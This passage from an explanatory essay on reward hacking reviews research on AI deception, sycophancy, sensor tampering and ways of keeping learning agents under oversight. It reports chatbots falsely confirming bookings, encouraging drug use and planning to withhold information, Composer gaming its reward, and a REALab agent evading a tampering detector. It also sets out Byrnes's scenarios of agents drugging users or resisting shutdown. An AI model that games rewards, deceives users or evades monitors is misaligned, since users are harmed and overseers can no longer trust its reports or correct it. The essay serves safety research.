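It did, however, improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, where lower is better. On a test of whether a model changes its answers to match the user's opinion, the original model scored 0.14 and the therapy model with added safety data scored 0.06. On a test of toxic language, they scored 0.12 and 0.04. By these measures the therapy model was safer than the original, although it still encouraged addictions. The model that targeted 2% of users scored 0.13 and 0.10 on the two tests, so they did not detect the targeting either. Williams and colleagues say that user-feedback training often has no effect on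 such benchmarks. The booking model's scores did not change, but when all therapy users were gameable and there was no safety data, both scores rose by half, to 0.21 and 0.18.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, filter harmful conversations out of those selected for training. Williams and colleagues tried basing the filter on a general question about harm, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a cut-off at 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and the benefits of the harm scale and the thumbs-down examples did not add up when the two were combined.

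In the booking setting, the filter received the tool's error message and explicit instructions that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. The trained model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user who drops the idea may never learn that the booking system was down, whereas a false confirmation is discovered when the user arrives without a ticket.

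The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and action-advice settings, it missed much of the subtler manipulation. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still made the model harmful. Perhaps the ratings still favoured the more indulgent of these replies, and the model extended the pattern. Carroll compared the process to "whack a mole", because when one form of manipulation is removed, another can take its place while the incentive remains.

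Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely mentioned exploiting anyone. In one case, the model wrote that a man tempted to take methamphetamine needed the drug to keep his job, and it planned not to mention the negative consequences. A chain-of-thought monitor could catch this if it checked for plans to withhold information, but not if it looked only for malicious motives.

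These experiments show how exploitable feedback affects training, but they don't measure how many real users give such feedback. The gameable users consistently rewarded approval of harmful plans because the researchers designed them to. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to cause the problem. Their 2% result supports this, provided that real users also reveal that they are gameable. Real users would probably be less consistent and give less obvious clues.

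### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a production system showed a milder form of the problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, the company had changed the model's standing instructions to limit this behaviour. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

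OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. The chatbot's memory of its users also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

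The postmortem supports a role for user feedback, but it does not show how much difference the thumbs signal made, because OpenAI did not report retraining the model without that signal. OpenAI called the analysis an early assessment.

The explanation of why testing failed is more conclusive. The model's results on OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this check relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward and had the same blind spot. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy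 tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

### What real users reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a production test in which real users supplied the reward. The developers trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions to a chatbot's messages, then randomly assigned users to a baseline model or to one of two models trained with moderate or heavy weight on the predicted reactions. Each version handled at least a million prompts. More weight brought more Love reactions, but the model with the heaviest weighting also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye. This is reward hacking, though much less harmful than the behaviour in the simulations.

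*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest 2026 study of what users approve of. The researchers used an automated system to classify conversations with Anthropic's Claude by "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, or that users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

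Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had above-average approval for all three types. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values. Users who had acted against their values often showed signs of regret, for instance over sending a message that Claude had drafted. As with the delayed ratings in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, users seem to judge more harshly once they recognise the harm.

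The study measured what users approved of, but not what a model would learn from their approval. Users who click thumbs up or down may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They chose 360 artificial prompts likely to produce disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger subsets. Selecting from larger subsets did not change the share of disempowering replies much. This reward model therefore neither strongly favoured such replies, as raw user ratings might, nor reliably discouraged them.

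Evidence also suggests that immediate approval is a poor guide to what benefits users over time. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presented studies by the UK AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological or social benefits.

Sycophancy remains common in newer chatbots. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports rates of moral sycophancy, which generally means taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. In the ordinary chat interface, rates ranged from about 21% for Gemini 3 Flash to about 45% for ChatGPT-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate was about 43% in the chat interface but 82% through the programming interface that developers use. This gap suggests that a chatbot's instructions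 and settings can matter as much as its training.

Sycophancy may also come from parts of training other than user feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy in models before any training on human preferences, and a later test on OpenAI's base models that did not reproduce the finding.

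## The proposal to train agents on grounded rewards

A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings gets its reward before anyone knows whether its advice was good. David Silver and Richard Sutton propose rewarding agents for what happens afterwards. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. They argue for the change mainly as a way to build agents that surpass human experts. It also bears on rater manipulation, because it changes how much reward an agent can get by persuading people of something false.

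### Human judgment as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton use the word "prejudgement" for a rating that an expert gives an action without seeing its consequences. An agent that learns from such ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Suppose a fitness assistant proposes an unusual exercise plan that would work better than the standard one. If the expert rates it poorly, training makes the assistant less likely to propose it again, and nobody finds out that it would have worked better.

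Silver and Sutton make the same point with the history of science. An agent trained on expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and agreeing more closely with those experts would not have taken it beyond Newtonian physics. Physicists made that advance by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both domains, however, the measurement and the outcome are practically the same. The rules of Go define winning, and a sound proof checker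 accepts only valid proofs. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never progressed from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They expect this to change now because agents can operate computers and draw on many real-world signals.

### One reward from many signals

The signals Silver and Sutton list include profit, exam results, error rates, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels. No single signal would suit a general assistant, because its users want different things. They therefore suggest that the reward function could itself be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and returns one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken; for one who wants to learn Spanish, it might be an exam result.

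They give no formula, but a simple one for fitness would be

reward = a × hours of sleep + b × thousands of steps − c × resting heart rate.

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a day with 7 hours of sleep, 8,000 steps and a resting heart rate of 60 gives a reward of 7 + 4 − 6 = 5.

Learning then happens on two levels, which Silver and Sutton call bi-level optimisation. On the lower level, the agent changes its behaviour to increase this number. On the upper level, the system changes a, b and c to increase the user's satisfaction. If the user complains of sore knees, the system might lower b so that walking counts for less. The sensors supply a reward every day and the user comments only now and then, so a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of learning.

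Much of Silver and Sutton's safety case depends on the upper level. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They reply that signs of human concern could change the reward function before that happened, much as people revise the goals they set each other when they notice somebody gaming the system, though they add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also think the time that real-world experiments take would slow AI self-improvement. They concede that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret.

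They do not discuss agents that tamper with their own sensors. But one benefit they list is that they expect an agent that learns from experience to find ways around malfunctioning hardware, and an agent with that skill may also find ways around hardware that works.

### When a false confirmation earns nothing

The proposal is strongest in cases like the one where Williams and colleagues' chatbot falsely confirmed a restaurant booking after the booking tool had failed. Suppose the reward depended on whether the restaurant seated the couple at 7:30, rather than on the user's rating. The false confirmation would then earn nothing, however convincing it was. Neither would talking the couple out of going, which the model learned to do when the researchers filtered its training data. Unlike a filter, this reward makes every form of manipulation useless without having to detect any of them.

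However, the grounded reward gives the chatbot no incentive to be honest. When the tool fails, a chatbot that admits the failure also gets no reward, because the couple still has no table. Developers would need another measurement to reward the admission, such as whether the couple found somewhere else to eat.

Delaying the ratings helped in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, which supports part of this case. But the raters were still people, or language models standing in for them, so the result is better evidence for waiting to see the consequences than for replacing people with instruments.

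The argument depends on the measurement tracking the outcome for everything the agent might learn to do, not only for ordinary behaviour. A transplant patient's report of feeling wonderful after skipping a dose would fail this test. The argument also depends on the agent being unable to change the measurement except by achieving the outcome. If a restaurant keeps its seating record in the same system that the agent uses for bookings, the agent may be able to mark a couple as seated when they have not been.

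The remaining assumption is that the reward no longer depends on anyone's approval. Silver and Sutton's design violates this assumption because its upper level optimizes user satisfaction. Their list of grounded signals also includes "likes", which are direct expressions of approval.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, replied within the month in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents that learn from experience, but he expects the proposed rewards to make such agents callously indifferent to people and cooperative only while it serves them.

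He goes through Silver and Sutton's examples and looks for the easiest way for an agent to score well. If "steps taken" means steps recorded by a tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts sleep, the agent can drug the user. It can bribe or threaten whoever administers the Spanish exam. A sufficiently powerful agent could also force the user into endless cardio training and prevent anyone from switching it off.

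Byrnes thinks user feedback does not solve this, because it gives the agent one more thing to exploit. On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course, though he added that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes answers that an agent rewarded for fewer distress signals can get more reward by forcing or modifying people to give fewer of them.

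In the two-level design, an agent that only maximises its current reward formula gains nothing directly from pleasing the user. The upper level can still favour flattery, because it keeps whichever formulas produce good feedback, however the agent obtained it. If a reward for messages read happened to produce a more flattering agent, and users rated that agent more highly, the upper level would give messages read more weight. An agent that plans ahead also has a reason to influence the user, since the feedback decides which formula it will face later. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the user's feedback can also be treated as the agent's single overall reward, in which case the user's response is a target in the same way as under RLHF.

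Byrnes mainly replies that the two-level design can only choose among the reward functions available to it. He pictures a system that sets weights on 100 real-world inputs, such as body mass index and company profits, though he admits he may have misread a vague description. If every combination of weights leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, the system is choosing within a "100-dimensional snake pit". The fitness formula has a mild version of this problem. A paint shaker that adds 20,000 steps raises the day's reward from 5 to 15. If the system lowers b from 0.5 to 0.2, cheating with the shaker still raises the reward, from 2.6 to 6.6.

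How widely this argument applies depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only send messages cannot push most of these signals to extremes, so many of the formulas may be harmless for it. Byrnes accepts that developers can currently train an agent, see what goes wrong, switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to keep working, and to stay profitable, until agents plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what they are doing. He also expects developers to train away the early warning signs and believe they have solved the problem. Silver and Sutton's hope of correcting rewards by trial and error therefore holds only while errors remain visible and reversible. Byrnes told Shapira (2026), in *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, that he has not softened his view since.

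Byrnes's second objection would hold even if the measurement were perfect. Many agents choose between plans using a value function, a learned estimate of future reward that can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. The reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer. He thinks that a safe reward function probably exists, but that nobody has found one.

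### A reward button pressed late

An exchange in the comments produced a simpler form of grounded reward. A commenter argued that reward hacking would hold back capabilities too. If training rewarded research papers that looked good but did not work, companies would not get useful researchers, so they would have to solve the problem for their own sake. The commenter also pointed out that systems like AlphaZero had succeeded where developers could easily build an environment the agent could not hack.

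Byrnes replied that companies have an easy short-term fix, which is to give a person a reward button and tell them not to press it until the result is clearly good. Someone who asks an agent to earn a billion dollars can look at the bank balance, wait a while and investigate before pressing. The commenter objected that keeping people in the loop would destroy most of the value of automation, but Byrnes's proposal involves a person only at the end, and people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would have to learn from very infrequent rewards, which Byrnes expects future systems to be able to do.

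The button keeps ordinary persuasive falsehoods from earning reward, because a business plan that only sounds good brings no money into the account. Byrnes says the button would fail if an agent became capable enough to seize it, or to brainwash or threaten its owner. Developers could delay this by keeping cryptographic reward tokens in a guarded bunker with no network connection, but he does not think that would work forever. He says the button also fails for work such as alignment research, which has no equivalent of a bank balance. The agent would learn to produce arguments that convince the person pressing the button, and experts in the field have disagreed for years about which arguments are right.

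The commenter thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. That is true of an umbrella or a formal proof, but less clear when checking means reading an argument. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an AI judge could see each mathematical solution in full, but its verdicts still became less reliable as training went on. When no measurement can settle whether a solution is good, the reward is again a person's or a model's opinion, which brings back the problems of RLHF.

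### A health agent rewarded by a wearable

The fitness formula lets us test the proposal against particular exploits. Suppose the agent can message the user, order products and access the tracker's app, and the user also gives a weekly satisfaction score. The paint shaker and the drugged sleep come from Byrnes, and the others are further illustrations.

| What the agent does | Why the reward rises | Type of failure |
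|---|---|---|
| Replaces swimming and weight training with walking | The formula counts steps and ignores other exercise | Instrument, blind spot |
| Gets the user to take a strong sedative every night | The tracker correctly records long sleep | Instrument, blind spot |
| Has the tracker attached to a paint shaker | The tracker records steps that nobody took | Instrument, interference |
| Edits the sleep record in the app | The formula reads the false entry | Instrument, interference |
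| Sets pleasant exercises that do little good | The user enjoys them and cannot judge progress | Person, blind spot |
| Falsely tells the user that their heart is much healthier | The user believes it and gives a high score | Person, interference |

If developers drop the satisfaction score, the last two exploits no longer earn reward, but developers also lose the signal meant to correct the formula. The proposal therefore cannot both fully protect against rater manipulation and let users guide corrections.

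Even then, an agent may benefit from lying to the user. If it describes the sedative as harmless, the lie earns reward by changing what the user does and therefore the tracker's reading, even though the user no longer judges the agent. A reward based on consequences removes the advantage of lies that only win approval, but not of those that change the measurement.

Combining several signals gives some protection against crude tampering, but only if the agent has to corrupt each signal separately. A tracker on a paint shaker records steps but no believable pulse, so a formula that compared the two might catch it. An agent that edits the app defeats that check, because heart rate, sleep and steps all pass through the same records.

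Forced cardio training is also a problem that instruments would miss, and an extreme example. The readings would be accurate and the user might become fitter, but no sensor detects whether the user agreed to the training. Developers might fix the walking problem by also measuring strength, but the value of consent is much harder to put into a formula.

### Composer and its users

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, already trains its Composer model on how users respond to the model's work. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026), the company deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of user interactions and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

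The developers wanted to avoid the errors that simulated users introduce. They compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live traffic and reported that its edits remained in the user's code 2.28% more often, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The method combines grounded reward with user feedback, as Silver and Sutton's design does, because the survival of an edit is closer to a measured consequence and a dissatisfied message is closer to a rating.

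Composer learned two exploits. One involved tool calls, which the model issues to read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded any example with an incorrectly formatted call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits dropped steeply. The developers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

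Both exploits used blind spots in the reward. Composer avoided being measured on work that might have gone badly, as a student might skip an exam that counts only if taken. It did not cause any measurement to show a false success. The failed assumption was that the reward tracked the outcome for everything the model might do, including doing nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with, because people who need working code complain when they do not get it. They write that if the reward captures what users want, optimizing it leads "by definition" to a better model. The difficulty is meeting that condition, and in both exploits the reward failed to meet it. They also caught the clarifying questions by watching the editing rate, and do not credit complaints with revealing them. The episode does support Silver and Sutton's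 claim that developers can correct a faulty reward by trial and error, at least when the model's exploits show up in the statistics.

These users usually give feedback within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, and a subtle bug can easily go unnoticed for that long. The developers expect agents to take on longer tasks and users to give feedback less often, but on a complete result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that a later version also found workarounds when software tests, rather than users, supplied the reward.

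### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and had added six "cofounders" by September (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training (*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, 2026).

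In August 2025, Sutton presented OaK, a design in which every component of the agent keeps learning (Amii, *The OaK Architecture*, 2025). In 2026 he founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Javed named Composer as an existing example of continual learning, but called it inefficient because it pools data from so many users. He wants each user to be able to teach their own copy. Each copy might then develop its own exploit, so a developer could no longer rely on a statistic like Composer's overall editing rate to detect exploits.

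Sutton and Silver disagree about simulation. Sutton told Sequoia that the world is so complex that any simulation of it is "microscopic", and Javed wants agents to build their own simulators from experience. Silver intends to develop his system inside simulations, which he regards as a safety measure. He told Will Knight of Wired that researchers will be able to see how an agent treats others, including lesser intelligences (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, 2026).

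A simulation would let researchers observe bad behaviour before it could hurt anyone, which partly addresses Byrnes's worry about corrections that come too late. It would reveal measurement tampering only if the simulated world contained the sensors and records that produce the reward and the agent could reach them. If the simulator computes the reward where the agent can't reach it, even an agent that would attach a tracker to a paint shaker has no opportunity to do so.

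## Sensor tampering in formal models and small test environments

In most simulations, an agent cannot tamper with its reward because a program outside the simulated world computes it. Since 2017, researchers at DeepMind and several universities have analyzed mathematically what happens without that protection, and some have built small worlds in which the agent can tamper with its own reward. The mathematical work identified exact conditions under which an agent gains by tampering. It also led to two training methods that remove much of the incentive to tamper. Both rely on an overseer's judgment of actions, as RLHF does.

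### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The sensor then reports the maximum reward, although the robot is doing nothing useful. For each state s of the world, they separate the true reward R(s), which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward R̂(s), which the agent receives. A corruption function C links the two:

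R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In an ordinary state, C_s leaves the true reward unchanged, while in the shower it turns any true reward into 1. The agent sees only R̂. The definition covers blind spots as well as tampering. In another of the paper's examples, a boat-racing agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It got a high score without interfering with the scoring, but lost every race.

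Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the truth from the start. Suppose that any true reward function is possible, and any corruption function too. Then every policy π satisfies

Reg(π) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′),

where Reg is the regret in the worst possible case and the maximum runs over all policies π′. However well designed an agent is, its worst case is at least half as bad as that of the worst policy there is. Results of this kind are known as "no free lunch" theorems.

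The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. If it averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. Similarly, the house robot can't tell from its readings alone whether the false one is the high reading in the shower or the reading it gets when it bakes a cake.

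Designers usually know something about their sensors, so the paper next assumes that at most q states are corrupt and that certain states, such as the laboratory, are safe. These assumptions do not protect an agent that learns only from its own reward, even if it treats the reward as evidence of what the designers want rather than as the goal itself. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with n risky states in which such an agent has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.99 for 100 states. The agent cannot tell which readings are false, so it settles on the state with the best reading, which may be the corrupt one.

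### Checking a state from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so the robot has no other reading to check the shower's false one against. The robot would do better if it could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. It helps because the corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report is about, so water in the sensor does not change what the person in the kitchen says.

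With decoupled feedback, an agent can receive reports about a state's reward while it is in other states. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if at most q states give corrupt reports, such an agent can learn the true reward of every state, provided each state is reported on from a safe state or from more than 2q states. If q is three, seven reports are enough, because at least four are correct and agree with each other. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's reward is reported only from that state, so without a safe state this works only if q is zero. Suitable sources of feedback include a supervisor who evaluates situations when the robot is back in the laboratory, and stories about states the agent is not in. Watching a person act helps less, because the person's actions carry information mainly about states close to the current one.

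When an agent has no second source of information about its reward, it can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. A "quantilising" agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm (Q-learning) averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent observed about the same reward but earned a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one goal tile, its true reward fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. The method needs good states to outnumber corrupt ones, which may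 not be the case when an agent can tamper in many ways.

### The reward function, its feedback and its inputs

The 2017 model does not distinguish between ways of corrupting a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) classifies them by which part of the process the agent changes. An agent can tamper with the reward function, which is the program that computes the reward, or with the inputs to that program. It can also tamper with the function indirectly, by distorting the feedback that people use to train or update it.

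The health agent from the previous section could tamper with the function by raising the weight on steps in the formula, with the feedback by distorting the weekly satisfaction score that the system uses to adjust the weights, or with the inputs by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Measurement tampering is mostly tampering with inputs. Distorting feedback that comes from a person is often evaluator manipulation.

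Everitt and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want a = 1 and b = −1, but the program mistakenly starts with the signs reversed. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by stepping on a special tile. An ordinary agent does best by setting both numbers to 1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it then receives 2 per step, while the intended formula would give 0.

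One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that a plan to change the function earns no extra reward. The effect depends on whether the agent takes into account that a changed function would change its own later behaviour. If it does, it has a reason to keep the current function, and on the grid it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though the function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the special tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds. The first kind of agent would be a poor fit for Silver and Sutton's two-level design, which depends on users being able to correct the reward.

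One proposed remedy for feedback tampering is to reward the agent according to the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had done something harmless, such as walking up to the user and waiting. The agent then gains nothing by influencing the user's actual feedback. However, it has to predict what would have happened in that hypothetical case, and it may ignore a real correction that the user makes only because of something the agent did.

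A second grid shows input tampering. The reward function receives a view of only four tiles near the agent and counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can add fake diamonds to the view, as if it had taped small pictures to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling the view with fakes and walking to the goal area. Because the camera still accurately shows whatever is in front of it, Everitt and colleagues define input tampering by the relation between the sensor reading and the facts that matter for the task, here the number of real diamonds. That definition arguably covers the robot hand that hovered in front of its camera.

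If the agent has to navigate with the same camera that its reward function uses, taping over the lens also blinds the agent, which makes tampering less attractive. Giving the reward function a separate sensor removes this deterrent, even though it may look like the safer choice.

The paper's main practical remedy for input tampering is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to the lens can still keep track of where the real ones are. This works only if developers can read the agent's beliefs correctly, which researchers also attempt when they train a probe on a model's activations. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal the truth, since otherwise its beliefs need not track the real diamonds. Everitt and colleagues derived these results for idealised agents and left experiments with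 trained ones to later work.

### Working through a hidden error message

Lang and colleagues analyse a related case, in which the evaluator sees only part of what happened. They give a numerical example of an assistant that hides a failed installation, which lets readers calculate when hiding the failure increases the assistant's reward.

The assistant first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a software package for running calculations on graphics chips. A successful installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages suppressed. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, because the user dislikes having failures hidden. Successes appear in the log either way.

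If the log says nothing about CUDA, the user cannot tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver or hid a failure. Suppose the user gives the hidden failure a probability of h. The user then values the silent log at

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

If r = 1, h = 0.5 and the installation succeeds half the time, the silent log is worth −2 to the user.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
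|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to try the installation and log any error, but RLHF favours suppressing errors. Suppressing them raises the user's average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and also raises the perceived value. Lang and colleagues call this combination deceptive inflation. They also trained an agent on the choices of a simulated user with these values, and the agent learned to suppress errors.

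In general, when trying the installation is worthwhile, the assistant gains by hiding errors whenever h is below 5/(5 + r), or about 0.83 if r = 1. Below that level of suspicion, a silent log looks better than a logged failure, and at exactly that level the two look equally bad.

Greater suspicion creates a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and h is 0.9. The assistant should stop after the driver, which is truly worth 1, but stopping leaves a silent log that the suspicious user values at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging any error averages −2.5, so RLHF favours the attempt, which shows the user that nothing was hidden. This is overjustification, because the assistant gives up 3.5 in true value to stop the user from underestimating it.

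Lang and colleagues write about human evaluators, but their calculation applies to any rule that gives each log a value, such as a program that reads the log and prints a score. Suppose the program gives 1 point for the driver, adds 10 for a CUDA success message and subtracts 5 for an error message. A silent log then scores 1, as it would with a person with h = 0, and suppressing errors always scores higher than logging them. In the terms of the 2017 model, the hidden failure has a true value of −5 and an observed value of 1. If the developers made the program score a silent log as low as a logged failure, suppressing errors would gain nothing. But an assistant that sensibly stopped after the driver would also score badly, so it would have a reason to attempt hopeless installations.

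A person may grow suspicious or inspect the computer, while a program applies the same rule until somebody rewrites it. But developers can read the program to find out which events it confuses, whereas they have to guess h for a person. Lang and colleagues tested how much it would help to know h exactly and correct for it. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose wrongly, the correction led to the best action in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the case in the table because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers cannot infer separate values for the two from the user's choices.

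### Rewards stored in wooden-toy fashion

The formal results show when an agent has a reason to tamper, but a learning algorithm might never discover how. To test this, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world with no separate channel for rewards, so that the agent could interfere with them. The agent moves around and collects apples, and each reward is encoded as the distance between two blocks in the same room.

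To deliver a reward of 1, the system places the second block one unit from where the first block originally stood. The agent then receives the actual distance between the blocks as its reward. Pushing the second block changes only the next reward, because the system then puts that block back in place, but moving the first block makes every later reading wrong. An agent that shifts the first block 20 units in the right direction receives 21 for an apple worth 1, and 20 for doing nothing. The researchers track the true score separately, where the agent cannot affect it.

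The main experiment in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gave agents a task with small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

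An agent trained in the ordinary way tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true score of 1.0. A comparison agent, trained on rewards it could not tamper with, averaged 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it had nothing to gain by doing so.

The researchers also tried to punish tampering. They used labelled examples to train a neural network to detect it, and the network caught every tampering episode when tested on a separate agent trained in the ordinary way. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's output, and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without setting off the detector. It turned back and forth between the two blocks and shifted each a little at a time, instead of simply moving one. A detector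 that catches all tampering by existing agents can thus fail once it becomes part of the reward.

### Rating one action while taking another

The method that worked better, decoupled approval, makes two changes to ordinary training. The first replaces rewards with approval. At each step, an overseer rates how good an action would be in the current situation, including its long-term consequences, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest rating. Since the rating already accounts for the future, training ignores later ratings, so the agent gains nothing by walking towards a block now to receive a false rating later. It can still gain if a block is already within reach, because pushing the block can inflate the rating for that same push.

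The second change separates the action that the agent takes from the action that the overseer rates. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action from the same policy, the query, which it does not carry out.
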